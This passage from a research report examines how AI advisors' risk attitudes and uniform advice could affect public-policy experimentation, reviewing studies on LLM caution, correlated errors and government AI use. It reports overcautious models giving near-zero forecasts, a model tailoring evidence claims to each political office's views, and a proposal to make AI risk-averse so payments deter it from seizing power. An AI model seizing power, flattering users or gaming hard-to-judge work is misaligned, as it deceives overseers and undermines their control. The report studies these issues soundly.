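To see whether the caution affected economic work, Ouyang and colleagues gave Mistral transcripts in which executives of large American companies discussed their results with investors between 2015 and 2019. The model predicted from each transcript how the company would change its capital spending over the next year, on a scale from −1 (a substantial decrease) to 1 (a substantial increase). The original model's average score was 0.124. The average was 0.050 after training on harmlessness and 0.001 after training on all three principles.

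Scores from the versions trained on a single ethical principle predicted actual spending better than the original version's scores did, but scores from the fully trained version had no statistically significant link to spending. The researchers conclude that moderate alignment can help but that too much could lead companies to invest too little.

Risk aversion is not the only possible explanation. Whether a company plans to build a factory is a question of fact, so a forecaster's dislike of gambles should not change the answer. Answers of "no change" and answers that the transcript held no relevant information also both scored zero, so a model that had become less likely to give a definite answer would score near zero without being pessimistic. In a smaller test with 500 transcripts, the trained versions of all five models gave forecasts close to zero, including GPT-4o, even though the training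 had barely changed its ethics score or its bets. The training therefore probably had some effect besides caution over money that contributed to the result.

An advisor that nearly always predicts no change could still discourage exploration. If an agency asks whether a new reading program would raise scores, the model will probably predict no change, which gives the agency no reason to try it. Asking the model to accept more risk would not fix this, because a variance penalty is not the cause.

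### Models that work out the average

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States and with an imaginary agent that always chooses the highest average payoff. All of them chose between the same pairs of gambles. The researchers varied the order of the options, whether the options were described as gains or losses, and whether they asked for an explanation.

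The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems in steps, behaved much like the imaginary agent. Conversational models did not, and people resembled it least of all:

| | Correlation with the payoff-maximizing agent |
|---|---|
| Reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.86 to 1 |
| Conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5) | below 0.5 |
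| People | 0.14 |

The figure for people is low partly because the researchers chose gambles on which people tend not to pick the option with the highest average payoff. Conversational models did not choose much like people either. The closest, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.42 with human choices.

A model's choices may correlate weakly with the payoff maximizer's because the model is risk-averse, but also because it seeks risk or chooses erratically. Conversational models often changed their choice when the researchers swapped the order of the options, so some of their apparent attitude to risk may be a tendency to pick the first or last option. The comparison also used only three basic pairs of gambles. It therefore gives good evidence that the reasoning models penalized spread very little in these choices, but is less informative about how cautious the other models were.

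Training after a model's initial creation seems to explain much of the difference. Ge and colleagues compared openly available models that shared an origin but differed in their later training. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model in its ordinary version and like a reasoning model in the version trained for mathematics. Other parts of the training process seemed to have little effect. Ouyang and colleagues found that ethical training made models more cautious when they had to answer at once, while Mikaelson and colleagues found that most recent models were close to risk-neutral when they knew the odds. These results are easier to reconcile because later training in mathematics may largely replace the cautious reaction with a calculation.

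Public agencies, however, rarely know the odds. They have a record of what happened elsewhere, such as a program that did well in 15 of the 20 districts that tried it. Ge and colleagues tested this too by replacing the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past results. All the leading models then behaved less like the payoff maximizer. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, more noticeable for Gemini 2.5 Pro and dramatic for the conversational models. A reasoning model that is neutral about a stated 75% chance may therefore be less neutral about 15 successes in 20. Some of that caution would be sensible, since 20 results leave real doubt about the true rate. An untested policy is a more extreme case because it has no past results.

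### Financial advice from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, tested the advice AI models give people. They asked about 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send to an AI model for advice on spending and investing, then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22 to 89. Each year, the simulated person sent a real respondent's message, filled in with the simulated person's age, income and savings, and followed the reply exactly. A second query turned the written advice into dollar amounts. Most of the results come from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave similar ones.

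The researchers measured the caution in this advice by working out which preferences would lead a rational saver to behave the same way. On a standard scale of risk aversion, where 0 is risk-neutral, GPT-5.2's advice matched a value of 5.2 and Gemini's 5.1, which is moderate by the standards of economic research. A person at 5.2 would give up about 2.5% of their spending to avoid a coin flip between 10% more and 10% less. That sacrifice is roughly half the risk-aversion value multiplied by the variance of the proportional change in spending, so risk aversion works much like a variance penalty here.

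By this measure, the models penalized variance in their advice, but following that advice would have led most people to take more risk than they already did. A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and the rest kept about 40% of their financial wealth in them. Among simulated people who followed the advice, more than 99% owned stocks at some point, and an average of about 65% of their money was in stocks. The main exception was young adults, who were often advised to build up an emergency fund first.

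The same could happen with public policy. An advisor with a variance penalty makes agencies more cautious only if its penalty is larger than the one officials already apply. If an official would try a new program only when the expected gain is at least five points, and the advisor would recommend it at three, consulting the advisor leads to more trials.

An important limit of this comparison is that nearly all the stock investments the models recommended were in broad funds, whose ups and downs investors have recorded for decades. People who held individual stocks or assets such as gold or cryptocurrency put only 2% to 3% in each. Favoring broad funds is good financial advice, because spreading money across many companies removes risk at little cost. But taking a risk with such a long record is more like adopting a well-tested program with variable results than trying a new one.

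The figure of 5.2 is not a pure measure of caution either. To match the advice, the researchers had to assume that savers care slightly more about next year's spending than this year's, the opposite of what economists usually find. Even then, their model could not reproduce the low share of stocks recommended before age 45. When they replaced people's own messages with a detailed professional one, the implied patience became more normal, but risk aversion fell only to 4.7.

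The advice also depended on who was asking. Messages from women led to stock shares 3.5 percentage points lower than messages from men, and messages from people with little financial knowledge led to shares 2.4 points lower than those from people with more. Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a man" or a similar label at random to messages that did not mention gender, and found that about two-thirds of the gender gap came from what people wrote. The rest arose because the model answered the same question differently depending on the gender label. Agencies might get bolder or more cautious advice depending on how they describe themselves and their problem.

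### Why some researchers want risk-averse AI

Models may be becoming more risk-neutral, and some researchers want to reverse part of that trend. In a Forethought proposal, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill suggest making AI systems cautious about their own resources, so that small payments can dissuade them from trying to seize power.

Paying a risk-neutral AI would be prohibitively expensive. If it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it would refuse any offer of less than half the universe. An AI with the attitude described earlier, which values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, would accept about $394, even if it thought there was only a 51% chance that people would keep their promise. Spread over time, with future payments discounted at 10% a year, that comes to about 10 cents a day.

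The proposal recommends a kind of risk aversion in which the AI's choices between gambles don't depend on how much money it already has. Otherwise, the AI might become less risk-averse as payments accumulate over the years, until it is willing to risk rebelling. Too much risk aversion would also be a problem, because the AI might prefer a near-certain chance of stealing $10 to a less certain chance of earning $394.

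The safeguard can work even if the AI is not very cautious about small sums. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse than the one above would be almost neutral about gambles of around $1,000, and Forethought calculates that an offer of $3.94 million would still keep it from rebelling. That might be affordable if the AI is very productive.

Public policy involves much larger sums, so any spillover into advice would do more damage there. Suppose an AI advisor mistakenly treated a state's budget as its own money, and the state had a 50% chance of saving $100 million. The milder version would value that chance at about $693,000, and the more cautious version at $69. Either would reject almost any large policy trial in favor of a comparatively tiny sure saving.

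Forethought argues that this need not happen, since developers can reward an AI for being risk-neutral with a client's money. But it also warns that training in one area can change a model's behavior elsewhere. A model might learn risk aversion by imitating someone who is cautious with money, and that person might also be timid, unambitious or prone to regret when bets go badly. A timid advisor would be less likely to suggest an untested policy, even if its own pay did not depend on the result. Forethought recommends experiments to find out which kind of character the training produces.

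Risk aversion over resources could also make an AI that cares directly about human welfare risk-averse about welfare. It might then refuse a plan that would almost certainly help people greatly, because of a tiny added risk of disaster. Forethought therefore advises against combining this type of risk aversion with the goal of maximizing welfare, and prefers AI systems that follow instructions within set limits.

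Critics mainly object that such strong caution conflicts with the motives developers want an AI to have. An AI that runs a company or tries to solve a hard research problem has to risk some resources to get more. Critics also doubt that paying an AI will get good work on tasks people find hard to judge, because the AI would only need to make its work look good. Supporters reply that developers should still aim for good motives and treat risk aversion as a backup in case that fails. They add that most people are cautious with their own money, and this doesn't stop them from running companies. For work that is hard to judge, they suggest that developers could hold back a bonus until they can judge it.

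Policy advice is a difficult case for that reply, because a reform's results may take years to appear and may depend on many things besides the advice. Forethought accepts that the safeguard would also fail against an AI that was almost certain of winning, but hopes that less powerful, risk-averse systems would help people solve the problem before such an AI exists.

### Does trained caution spread?

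Developers can safely train an AI to be risk-averse only on small gambles, but the risk aversion has to hold when the AI could gain enormous power. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to be risk-averse when the stakes were low, then offered it imaginary prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it chose the safer option, which represented cooperating with people, about 2% of the time. It did so 65% to 67% of the time after training on worked answers, and 46% after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

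That result is encouraging for the safeguard but inadequate, since the model still took the dangerous gamble about a third of the time. The model's caution also partly carried over to choices about computing time, lives saved and a user's money, much as it did for the Gemma models mentioned earlier, and this is more relevant to policy advice.

Dhoot and colleagues tried a different method on four newer models. They wrote a description of a cautious character, with sentences such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained each model to imitate a copy of itself that had been given the description. They tried to prevent excessive caution by including examples of the character accepting a good gamble. Even so, the largest of Google's Gemma models became too cautious in every case where the two options were close in value.

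Part of the spillover may come from the 960 training situations, which included people seeking advice, charities making grants and staff deciding how to respond to emergencies. A model trained to be cautious on such questions is unlikely to learn that the caution applies only to its own money. Developers could probably reduce the problem by including examples in which the model is cautious for itself but risk-neutral for a client, although that would need testing.

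The training also made all four models more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. This impatience may affect exploration more than the caution does, because an impatient advisor would reject many trials that a patient one would recommend, even if both had the same risk tolerance.

A model that learns to be cautious in one question format can lose that caution in another. When Dhoot and colleagues let models divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu of options, models trained on worked answers to menu questions often put the entire budget into the gamble. A developer that tests for caution only with multiple-choice questions could therefore overestimate or underestimate how cautious a model's advice is in ordinary conversation.

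Some developers use "risk-averse training" in a different sense, for methods that aim to prevent rare but very harmful answers. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes such methods, which concentrate on a model's worst answers, whereas ordinary training improves its average answer. The newest method produces a single model and lets its operator choose, at each use, how much weight to give the worst answers. A model trained this way avoids saying harmful things but may still recommend risky policies. However, the training could also discourage such recommendations if the people who rate the model's answers count recommendations that turned out badly among the worst.

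### What a test on public policy would measure

Bets and investments leave out much of what an agency has to decide. Mikaelson and colleagues' questions about a school superintendent and a pension fund are closer to an agency's decisions, but they state the odds and allow only two choices. They also make it hard to distinguish a dislike of variance from a preference for the agency's current policy, because that policy usually has the more predictable results.

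One way to separate them is to vary the spread and find the point at which the advice changes. Suppose that an agency's current reading program reliably gives an average score of 68, and that a new program could score 12 points above or below its own average. The tester raises that average until the model recommends the new program. If this happens at 71, the model is deducting three points. The tester then repeats the question with half the spread and with double:

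| Reason for the deduction | Spread of 6 points either side | Spread of 12 | Spread of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for the status quo | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Penalty on the standard deviation | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Penalty on the variance | 0.75 | 3 | 12 |

The tester can also swap the labels so that the agency already uses the program with the wider spread. A model that penalizes spread should then recommend switching, while one that favors the status quo should recommend keeping the program. If a model penalizes thin evidence, the penalty should shrink when the tester adds more past results with the same average and spread. Some models change their answers with the order of the options, so the tester should also ask each question several times in different orders.

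None of this measures whether the advisor values learning. A test of that should use a new policy like the earlier example that pays either 70 or 44, which is worth trying only for its later benefits. A model that recommends trying it must be counting those benefits. The tester could then tell the model that 49 other states will see the results, and check whether it recommends a trial more often. The model should also be free to suggest a small pilot.

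The same questions should go to officials who have no AI advisor, to find out whether the model is more cautious than they are.

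## Do AI advisors give different institutions the same advice?

AI models tend to give very similar answers when researchers ask them the same short question. It is less clear whether the answers stay similar once users add details of their own situation, rework the answers, or find that everyone else has received them too. Most of the evidence comes from business, computer code and simulated markets, and little comes from government.

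If fifty states use the same model, they may all get the same answer. Different models may also give similar answers, so states may gain little by buying from different companies. Officials' final decisions may also be similar. Only similar decisions directly reduce what states can learn from each other, and similar advice doesn't necessarily lead to them.

### Strategic advice to firms

In March 2026, the business researchers Romasanta, Thomas and Levina reported that leading AI models recommend fashionable strategies to almost every company. Levina says in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* that the models did so "regardless of context".

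Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in 15,000 simulations, according to Rogelberg's *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (2026). (IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* puts the number in the tens of thousands.) Each model had to choose between two strategies, such as long-term or short-term growth, or using technology to replace workers or to assist them. The researchers expected the choices to vary if the models were responding to each company's situation, but the models mostly picked the same side. They often kept the same preference when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons. Detailed descriptions of the company weakened this preference only modestly, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*.

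A forced choice can make a weak preference look strong. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that assisting workers is the better strategy, and the details of each case move that estimate between 52% and 68%. The model will choose assisting workers every time, even though the details affected its estimate. In an ordinary conversation, it might describe the choice as close or suggest a mixture. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both strategies despite the instruction to choose.

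Human advisors also follow fashions. The researchers compare the models to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant". A company that replaces its junior consultants with a model may therefore lose little variety, unless the consultants would have followed different fashions.

Fashionable advice also isn't necessarily safe. If a new reading program came into fashion, a model with these habits might tell all fifty states to switch to it at once, which would make them more alike but expose them to a lot of risk. The study therefore supports the claim that institutions get similar advice, but not the claim that advisors penalize variance. Because fashions change, states that followed them together would still try several programs over the decades, but they could never compare their results with those of states using a different program at the same time.

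### Open-ended questions

An official who asks for ways to raise reading scores is asking a question with no single right answer, and a program that is never suggested is unlikely to get a trial. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 real questions of this kind and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They compared the answers by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how close the lists were, on a scale where 1 means identical.

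When one model answered the same question several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. When the researchers asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model gave the same nine-word answer.

Answers to unrelated questions score only 0.1 to 0.2, but that baseline is too low because any two sensible answers to the same question will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore scored pairs of answers that addressed the same question but expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Jiang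 and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. They described two visible groups of answers, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues used an AI model to label the comparisons in 2,150 of the original answers. A river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in 3.3%, and the rest were spread across dozens of other comparisons. The critics are right that there was no real second group, but about nine in ten answers still used the same idea.

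Answers about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, but the researchers could not establish how often people would make that comparison today. They ran a small pilot with human participants, but suspected that most of the answers came from AI.

A model that usually gave one answer but occasionally gave a variety of others would not necessarily end exploration. If it recommended the same reading program 90% of the time and other programs the rest of the time, an average of five states in fifty would still get a different recommendation. Those five might be enough for the other states to learn from, provided that the rare recommendations were sensible and those states followed them.

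### Shared mistakes

Two models may agree because both are right, so Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models agree when both are wrong. On 14,042 exam questions with four options each, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a harder set of questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

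Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. The models in this study are now old, but if the pattern has continued, using several companies' models protects agencies less as models improve.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with a person's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human rating had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that correlation may come from the person's ratings, because an odd rating would make both models appear wrong in the same direction.

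The researchers then simulated a job market in which 20 firms each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 75% if all the firms had used the same model for the same job and about 0.3% if each had ranked applicants at random. The 20 firms therefore gave applicants about as many separate chances as five or six firms ranking at random. Random ranking is not an ideal, since most firms ought to reject weak applicants. Still, twenty advisors may likewise give an untested policy far fewer than twenty independent chances of a trial.

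Legal questions are closer to government work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. An agency that checks one model's answer against several others may therefore only confirm a mistake they share.

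The paper also reports that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence if the questions had four options, because at least one of 15 people guessing at random would then be right 98.7% of the time. The 87% figure is also hard to interpret without human results, because exam writers choose wrong options that will tempt people, and human candidates may pick the same ones.

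### When difference pays

A state might deliberately ask for a program that its neighbors are not trying. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether models can differ from each other on purpose. They asked 16 models and 301 people in the United States to name things such as a city, a color or a flower. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward if they matched another participant, or if they differed. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer:

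| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two models, averaged over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

With no reward for matching or differing, the models gave much more similar answers than the people did. The people agreed 14% of the time, as they would if they chose evenly among about seven answers. The models' 58% agreement rate corresponds to fewer than two answers.

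Models do agree less when rewarded for differing, contrary to the description of this experiment in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*. Agreement between copies of a model fell by about half, and agreement across all pairs fell by more than three-quarters. People still did better at differing. The models' written reasoning was usually sound, since they looked for obscure answers, but copies of a model often found the same one. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy lowered agreement by only about two percentage points. Results also varied widely between models. With the reward for differing, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time and copies of Google's Gemma 3 agreed 93% of the time.

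So a state that wanted to differ from its neighbors would get some help from the model they all used, but probably more from another company's model. The comparison has limits because some reading programs, unlike flowers, are better answers than others, and advisors may have good reason to agree on them.

Ballestero and colleagues also cite research on more realistic judgments, which has had mixed results. Houser and colleagues (2026) found that models agreed with each other more than human resources professionals did when evaluating résumés. Imas and colleagues (2025) studied bargaining and found no evidence that AI made outcomes more uniform.

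### How much agreement is too much?

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they should both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they should agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 76%, they seem to share something that makes their answers more similar than their accuracy alone would explain.

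Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, explain why this conclusion may be wrong. Suppose that half the questions are easy and both models always answer them correctly. The other half are hard, and each model independently has a 60% chance of getting each one right. The models agree on all the easy questions and on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the hard ones, or 76% of all questions. All of the extra agreement comes from differences in difficulty between the questions.

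When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty in the exam data that Kim and colleagues had used, much of the excess agreement disappeared. Some pairs of models that had looked very similar now looked slightly less similar than expected. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers, so he was partly revising his own earlier interpretation.

Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide real similarity between models, because researchers usually estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. Suppose every model in a test has learned the same false belief and so fails the same 20% of questions. An analyst who treats those questions as impossibly hard will expect every model to fail them, and will find no excess agreement. Something similar happened when Jo and colleagues examined only OpenAI's models. The models seemed unrelated until the researchers added other companies' models,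 which showed that the questions were not equally hard for all models.

Jo and colleagues examined Kim and colleagues' two sets of exam data. In one, which covers about 70 prominent models, they could not tell whether the models were independent or all alike in ways the data could not reveal. In the other, which covers hundreds of mostly openly available models, models were more alike when they shared a developer or model family, which suggests some real monoculture. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any amount of agreement. They recommend using theory to decide how much agreement to expect, then checking whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines.

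For the fifty states, the most relevant baseline is what officials would decide without AI. When models all make the same mistake on a hard question, they reduce variety if officials would have disagreed, but not if officials would all have made that mistake too. This is true even when the difficulty of the question fully explains why the models agree. Comparisons with people, like the one by Ballestero and colleagues, are therefore more useful here than comparisons with hypothetical independent models.

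Agreement rates are especially misleading when one of the answers is rare. If an advisor recommends untested programs 5% of the time, two states that get independent recommendations will still agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, nearly always on keeping the old program. The table shows what happens to fifty states that follow the advice as their recommendations become more correlated. It uses the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model, in which the chance of a recommendation varies between programs but is the same in every state for a given program.

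| Correlation between two states' recommendations | How often two states agree | Chance that at least one of fifty tries a given program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 91.5% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 93.4% | 32% |
| 0.6 | 96.2% | 16% |
| 1 | 100% | 5% |

Raising agreement from 90.5% to 93.4% cuts the chance of a trial by about two-thirds, so measuring only how often advisors agree could miss most of the damage. The initial correlation between officials' decisions matters just as much. If it was already 0.3, an AI advisor that raised it to 0.6 would halve the chance of a trial, from 32% to 16%. Using fully independent states as the baseline would overstate the advisor's effect as a fall from 92% to 16%.

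### What people do with similar answers

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied people's finished work instead of the models' answers. He analyzed 61,565 programs submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where contestants compete on the same machine-learning problem.

Many of these programs need a starting number, or seed, for their random steps. Programmers generally regard the choice as unimportant, and many pick 42, after a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 91.9% by May 2026.

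To see whether more important choices had also converged, Burtch measured similarity in two ways. One compared the literal text of the code. The other used a model that places programs close together if they do similar things, even if their wording differs. After ChatGPT's release, programs within a contest became more alike in their text, but there was no statistically significant change in their approach. Most of the convergence was in routine matters such as variable names and commands for loading data and drawing graphs. The choice of machine-learning algorithms did not converge. The results were similar for contestants who had taken part before ChatGPT existed, so an influx of beginners does not explain them.

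The evidence that approaches stayed diverse is weaker than the evidence that code style converged. Relative to the earlier trend, the average distance between approaches changed by an estimated −0.0007 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0021 to +0.0006. The change for literal text was −0.0017, which falls inside that interval, so approaches may have converged about as fast as text did. A separate measure, the number of independent ways in which a contest's programs differ, supports Burtch's conclusion better, because it fell clearly for text but not at all for approach. However, contests in which more of the code comments looked AI-written had somewhat more similar approaches.

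Burtch suggests that people keep control of the choices they care about and leave the rest to the model. A Kaggle contestant might specify the algorithm but leave the random seed to the model. Kaggle also rewards contestants for beating everyone else's solution. Approaches could converge where people have no such reward, or where they let the model decide because they think it will choose better than they would.

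A state agency could be in either position. If officials have already chosen a reading program and ask a model to draft the regulations, fifty states may end up with similar regulations for different programs. If they ask which program to choose, they delegate the decision that matters for learning which policies work. The Kaggle result is reassuring about drafting requests but provides little evidence about requests to choose a program.

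### Markets that spread choices out

Institutions can also undo uniformity in AI advice after it appears. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulated markets in which 50 companies, each represented by an AI agent, chose among 20 trucking companies to ship their goods every day for 30 days. On the first day, the three most popular trucking companies together received an average of 79% of first choices. Within each market, agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same favorite.

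By the end of the month, the top three companies' share had fallen to 42%, compared with 18% if the agents had chosen at random. The most popular companies raised their prices, and they also ran out of trucks and had to turn customers away. When the researchers made prices respond more slowly, choices took longer to spread out but ended up about as spread out as before, so the limited number of trucks seems to have caused most of the spread. The lack of trucks also sent customers to new companies with no reviews, which greedy agents might otherwise never have tried.

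Using a mixture of the three companies' models had no clear effect, though with only five simulated markets the researchers could have missed a modest one. But telling the agents how many trucks each trucking company had left reduced the top three's share to 29%, compared with 46% in the markets without that information, and doubled the shippers' average gain.

Little of this applies to the choice of a reading program. The program does not run out when thirty states adopt it, so the thirty-first does not have to turn to an untested competitor. Learning what other states chose might even have the opposite effect. A shipper that learns a trucking company is full has a reason to look elsewhere, while an official who learns that forty states use a program may take that as a recommendation. Public policy has a few similar limits, such as a shortage of people who can train teachers in a new method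 or a federal grant that covers only three states, but where there are none, similar choices are more likely to stay similar.

### Where policy would become more alike

None of these studies directly measures policy advice to governments. The strategy study tested advice to companies using forced choices, and the legal test used questions about public rules that have right answers. Real agencies can also give an advisor far more local detail, including their budgets, laws and test scores. Detailed descriptions made only a modest difference in the strategy study, but detail may matter more in a choice between reading programs than in a choice between two buzzwords.

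How much AI advice makes policies converge probably depends on how much officials care about the decision. A governor who campaigned on a tax cut will ask a model how to write the law, not whether to cut taxes. On contested questions like this, AI may make the wording of laws more uniform while policies still differ by party.

Officials are more likely to let an advisor decide low-profile technical questions, such as which reading program to buy or what reminder to send people before a court date. A small agency may have no strong opinion on these questions and nobody free to research them. The effects of these policies are also relatively easy to measure, so shared advice could remove variety in the areas where states have the best chance of learning from it. But states copied each other's policies long before AI, so there may be less variety to lose than if all fifty had decided independently.

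## Do institutions follow shared advice?

Many public officials now use AI models, but mostly for routine work, and governments rarely record whether a model's advice changed a policy. There is better evidence on how officials respond to research and to human advisors shared by many institutions. It suggests that institutions often ignore advice to start something new, but follow a shared advisor closely when they would have to justify choosing differently.

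### What officials use AI for

The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* reviewed 200 government uses of AI and found that most served the public directly or supported internal operations. Fewer helped with policymaking, and very few helped evaluate policies. The sample does not represent all governments, but the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, also examined databases for the European Union and for Latin America and the Caribbean. In those databases, a category roughly matching policymaking made up about 20% to 30% of uses. Much of that is not advice about which policy to choose. For example, Germany's statistics office is exploring AI to estimate what it would cost people to comply with new regulations, and Helsinki used AI to draw alternative street plans for a public discussion.

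Newer figures show fast growth in AI use but a similar ranking of areas. In New Zealand, the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* counted 545 uses in 59 public organizations, up from 272 in the previous survey. Policy was a common area of use but ranked behind administration and digital technology. Only 167 of the 545 uses were in operation.

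A trade union surveyed more than 2,000 civil service managers in Britain. Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* reports that nearly two-thirds had used AI, but nine in ten of those used it only for basic administrative tasks such as managing meetings. About one in fifteen of all the managers surveyed therefore used it for anything more.

AI use may be heavier where people make policy. A quarter of the civil servants who answered the 2025 staff survey said that AI saved them at least an hour a week, as Dunton reported in *People Survey 2025* (2026). The share was 57% at the science and technology department but about 22% at the tax and welfare departments. Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour* attributes the gap partly to AI being easier to use for policy work than for large public services, and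 partly to differences in skills and access to tools. However, time saved is a poor measure of AI's influence, because an official can save an hour either by having a model summarize a long report or by letting it choose the policy.

Officials seem hopeful about AI without trusting it much. About 70% of respondents to a British public sector survey in Global Government Forum's *GenAI on the rise* agreed that generative AI could improve policy development and analysis. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports an average trust in AI of 4.5 out of 10 among 130 public sector staff surveyed in Scotland. Such officials may check a model's facts carefully but still consider only the options it lists.

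The clearest examples of AI in policy formation come from politicians. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he used ChatGPT for a "second opinion" on policy (Tavares, 2025, *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*). *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by the research group AlgorithmWatch, collects other examples from Germany, Switzerland and Britain. It reports that Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, tried an AI tool on a pension reform and was astonished by what it offered, including specific wording. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude. He dictates his thoughts, asks the model to structure them and add two or three ideas, and repeats this four or five times.

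The most dramatic case, the tariffs the United States announced in April 2025, is also the least certain. The tariffs seemed to follow a simple formula, and observers found that several chatbots suggested the same formula for fixing trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch calls the connection unprovable. The chatbots had also warned that the formula was crude and risky, so if officials did take it from a chatbot, they ignored the warning.

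### What the records leave out

To find out whether AI advice makes policies more alike, a researcher would need to know what officials asked, which model answered, what it recommended, what they then did and what they would have done otherwise. Hardly any of this is public. When AlgorithmWatch requested the digital minister's prompts under Germany's freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister, despite what he had told the newspaper. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its own minister. In Britain, *New Scientist* magazine obtained seven questions that the technology secretary had put to ChatGPT, including why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

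Governments may not have the information themselves. Thomas (2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*) reported from another information request that Britain's defence ministry keeps no central record of such use. The ministry leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces. When a member of the House of Lords asked in March 2026 about AI in drafting policy advice, the minister pointed to guidance and training (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

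Official registers also miss private use. The think tank Re:State asked 1,265 British civil servants whether they used AI at work, and 30% said yes. Of those, 59% (about 18% of everyone asked) at least sometimes used tools that their department had not provided, according to Hill (2026), in *Why we need a Scaling State*. Apolitical (2026), a network that trains public servants, reports a much higher rate of AI use among them, 76%. Differences in who answered and what counted as use could explain much of the gap, but even the basic rate of use is poorly known.

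The tools also change quickly. Britain's government built its own chatbot, Redbox, on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In summer 2025 it had over 6,000 users, who sent 30,000 messages a week, or about five each. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could use Microsoft's Copilot for free. AlgorithmWatch reports that the Cabinet Office was moving to Google's Gemini and that the justice ministry had bought ChatGPT for 2,500 staff. So even one national government gets advice from several AI tools, though all of them come from a few American companies.

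Small tests by AlgorithmWatch suggest that officials who use the same model may each get advice that matches what they already believe. AlgorithmWatch had a model draft replies to two political offices that asked what the evidence on AI regulation supported. The model wrote to the center-left office that the evidence favored strong regulation and to the center-right office that it favored caution, with medium confidence both times. Other tests did not produce such reversals, so this result shows that they can happen but not how often. Where they happen, relying on a shared model would preserve differences between parties while making each party's policies look better supported than they are.

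Within one ministry, ten officials who ask the same model similar questions may send their minister ten similar recommendations, and the minister may mistake these for independent judgments. A reviewer cannot detect this from a single document, so the ministry would have to compare how its staff use AI.

### Mayors who listened and cities that did not

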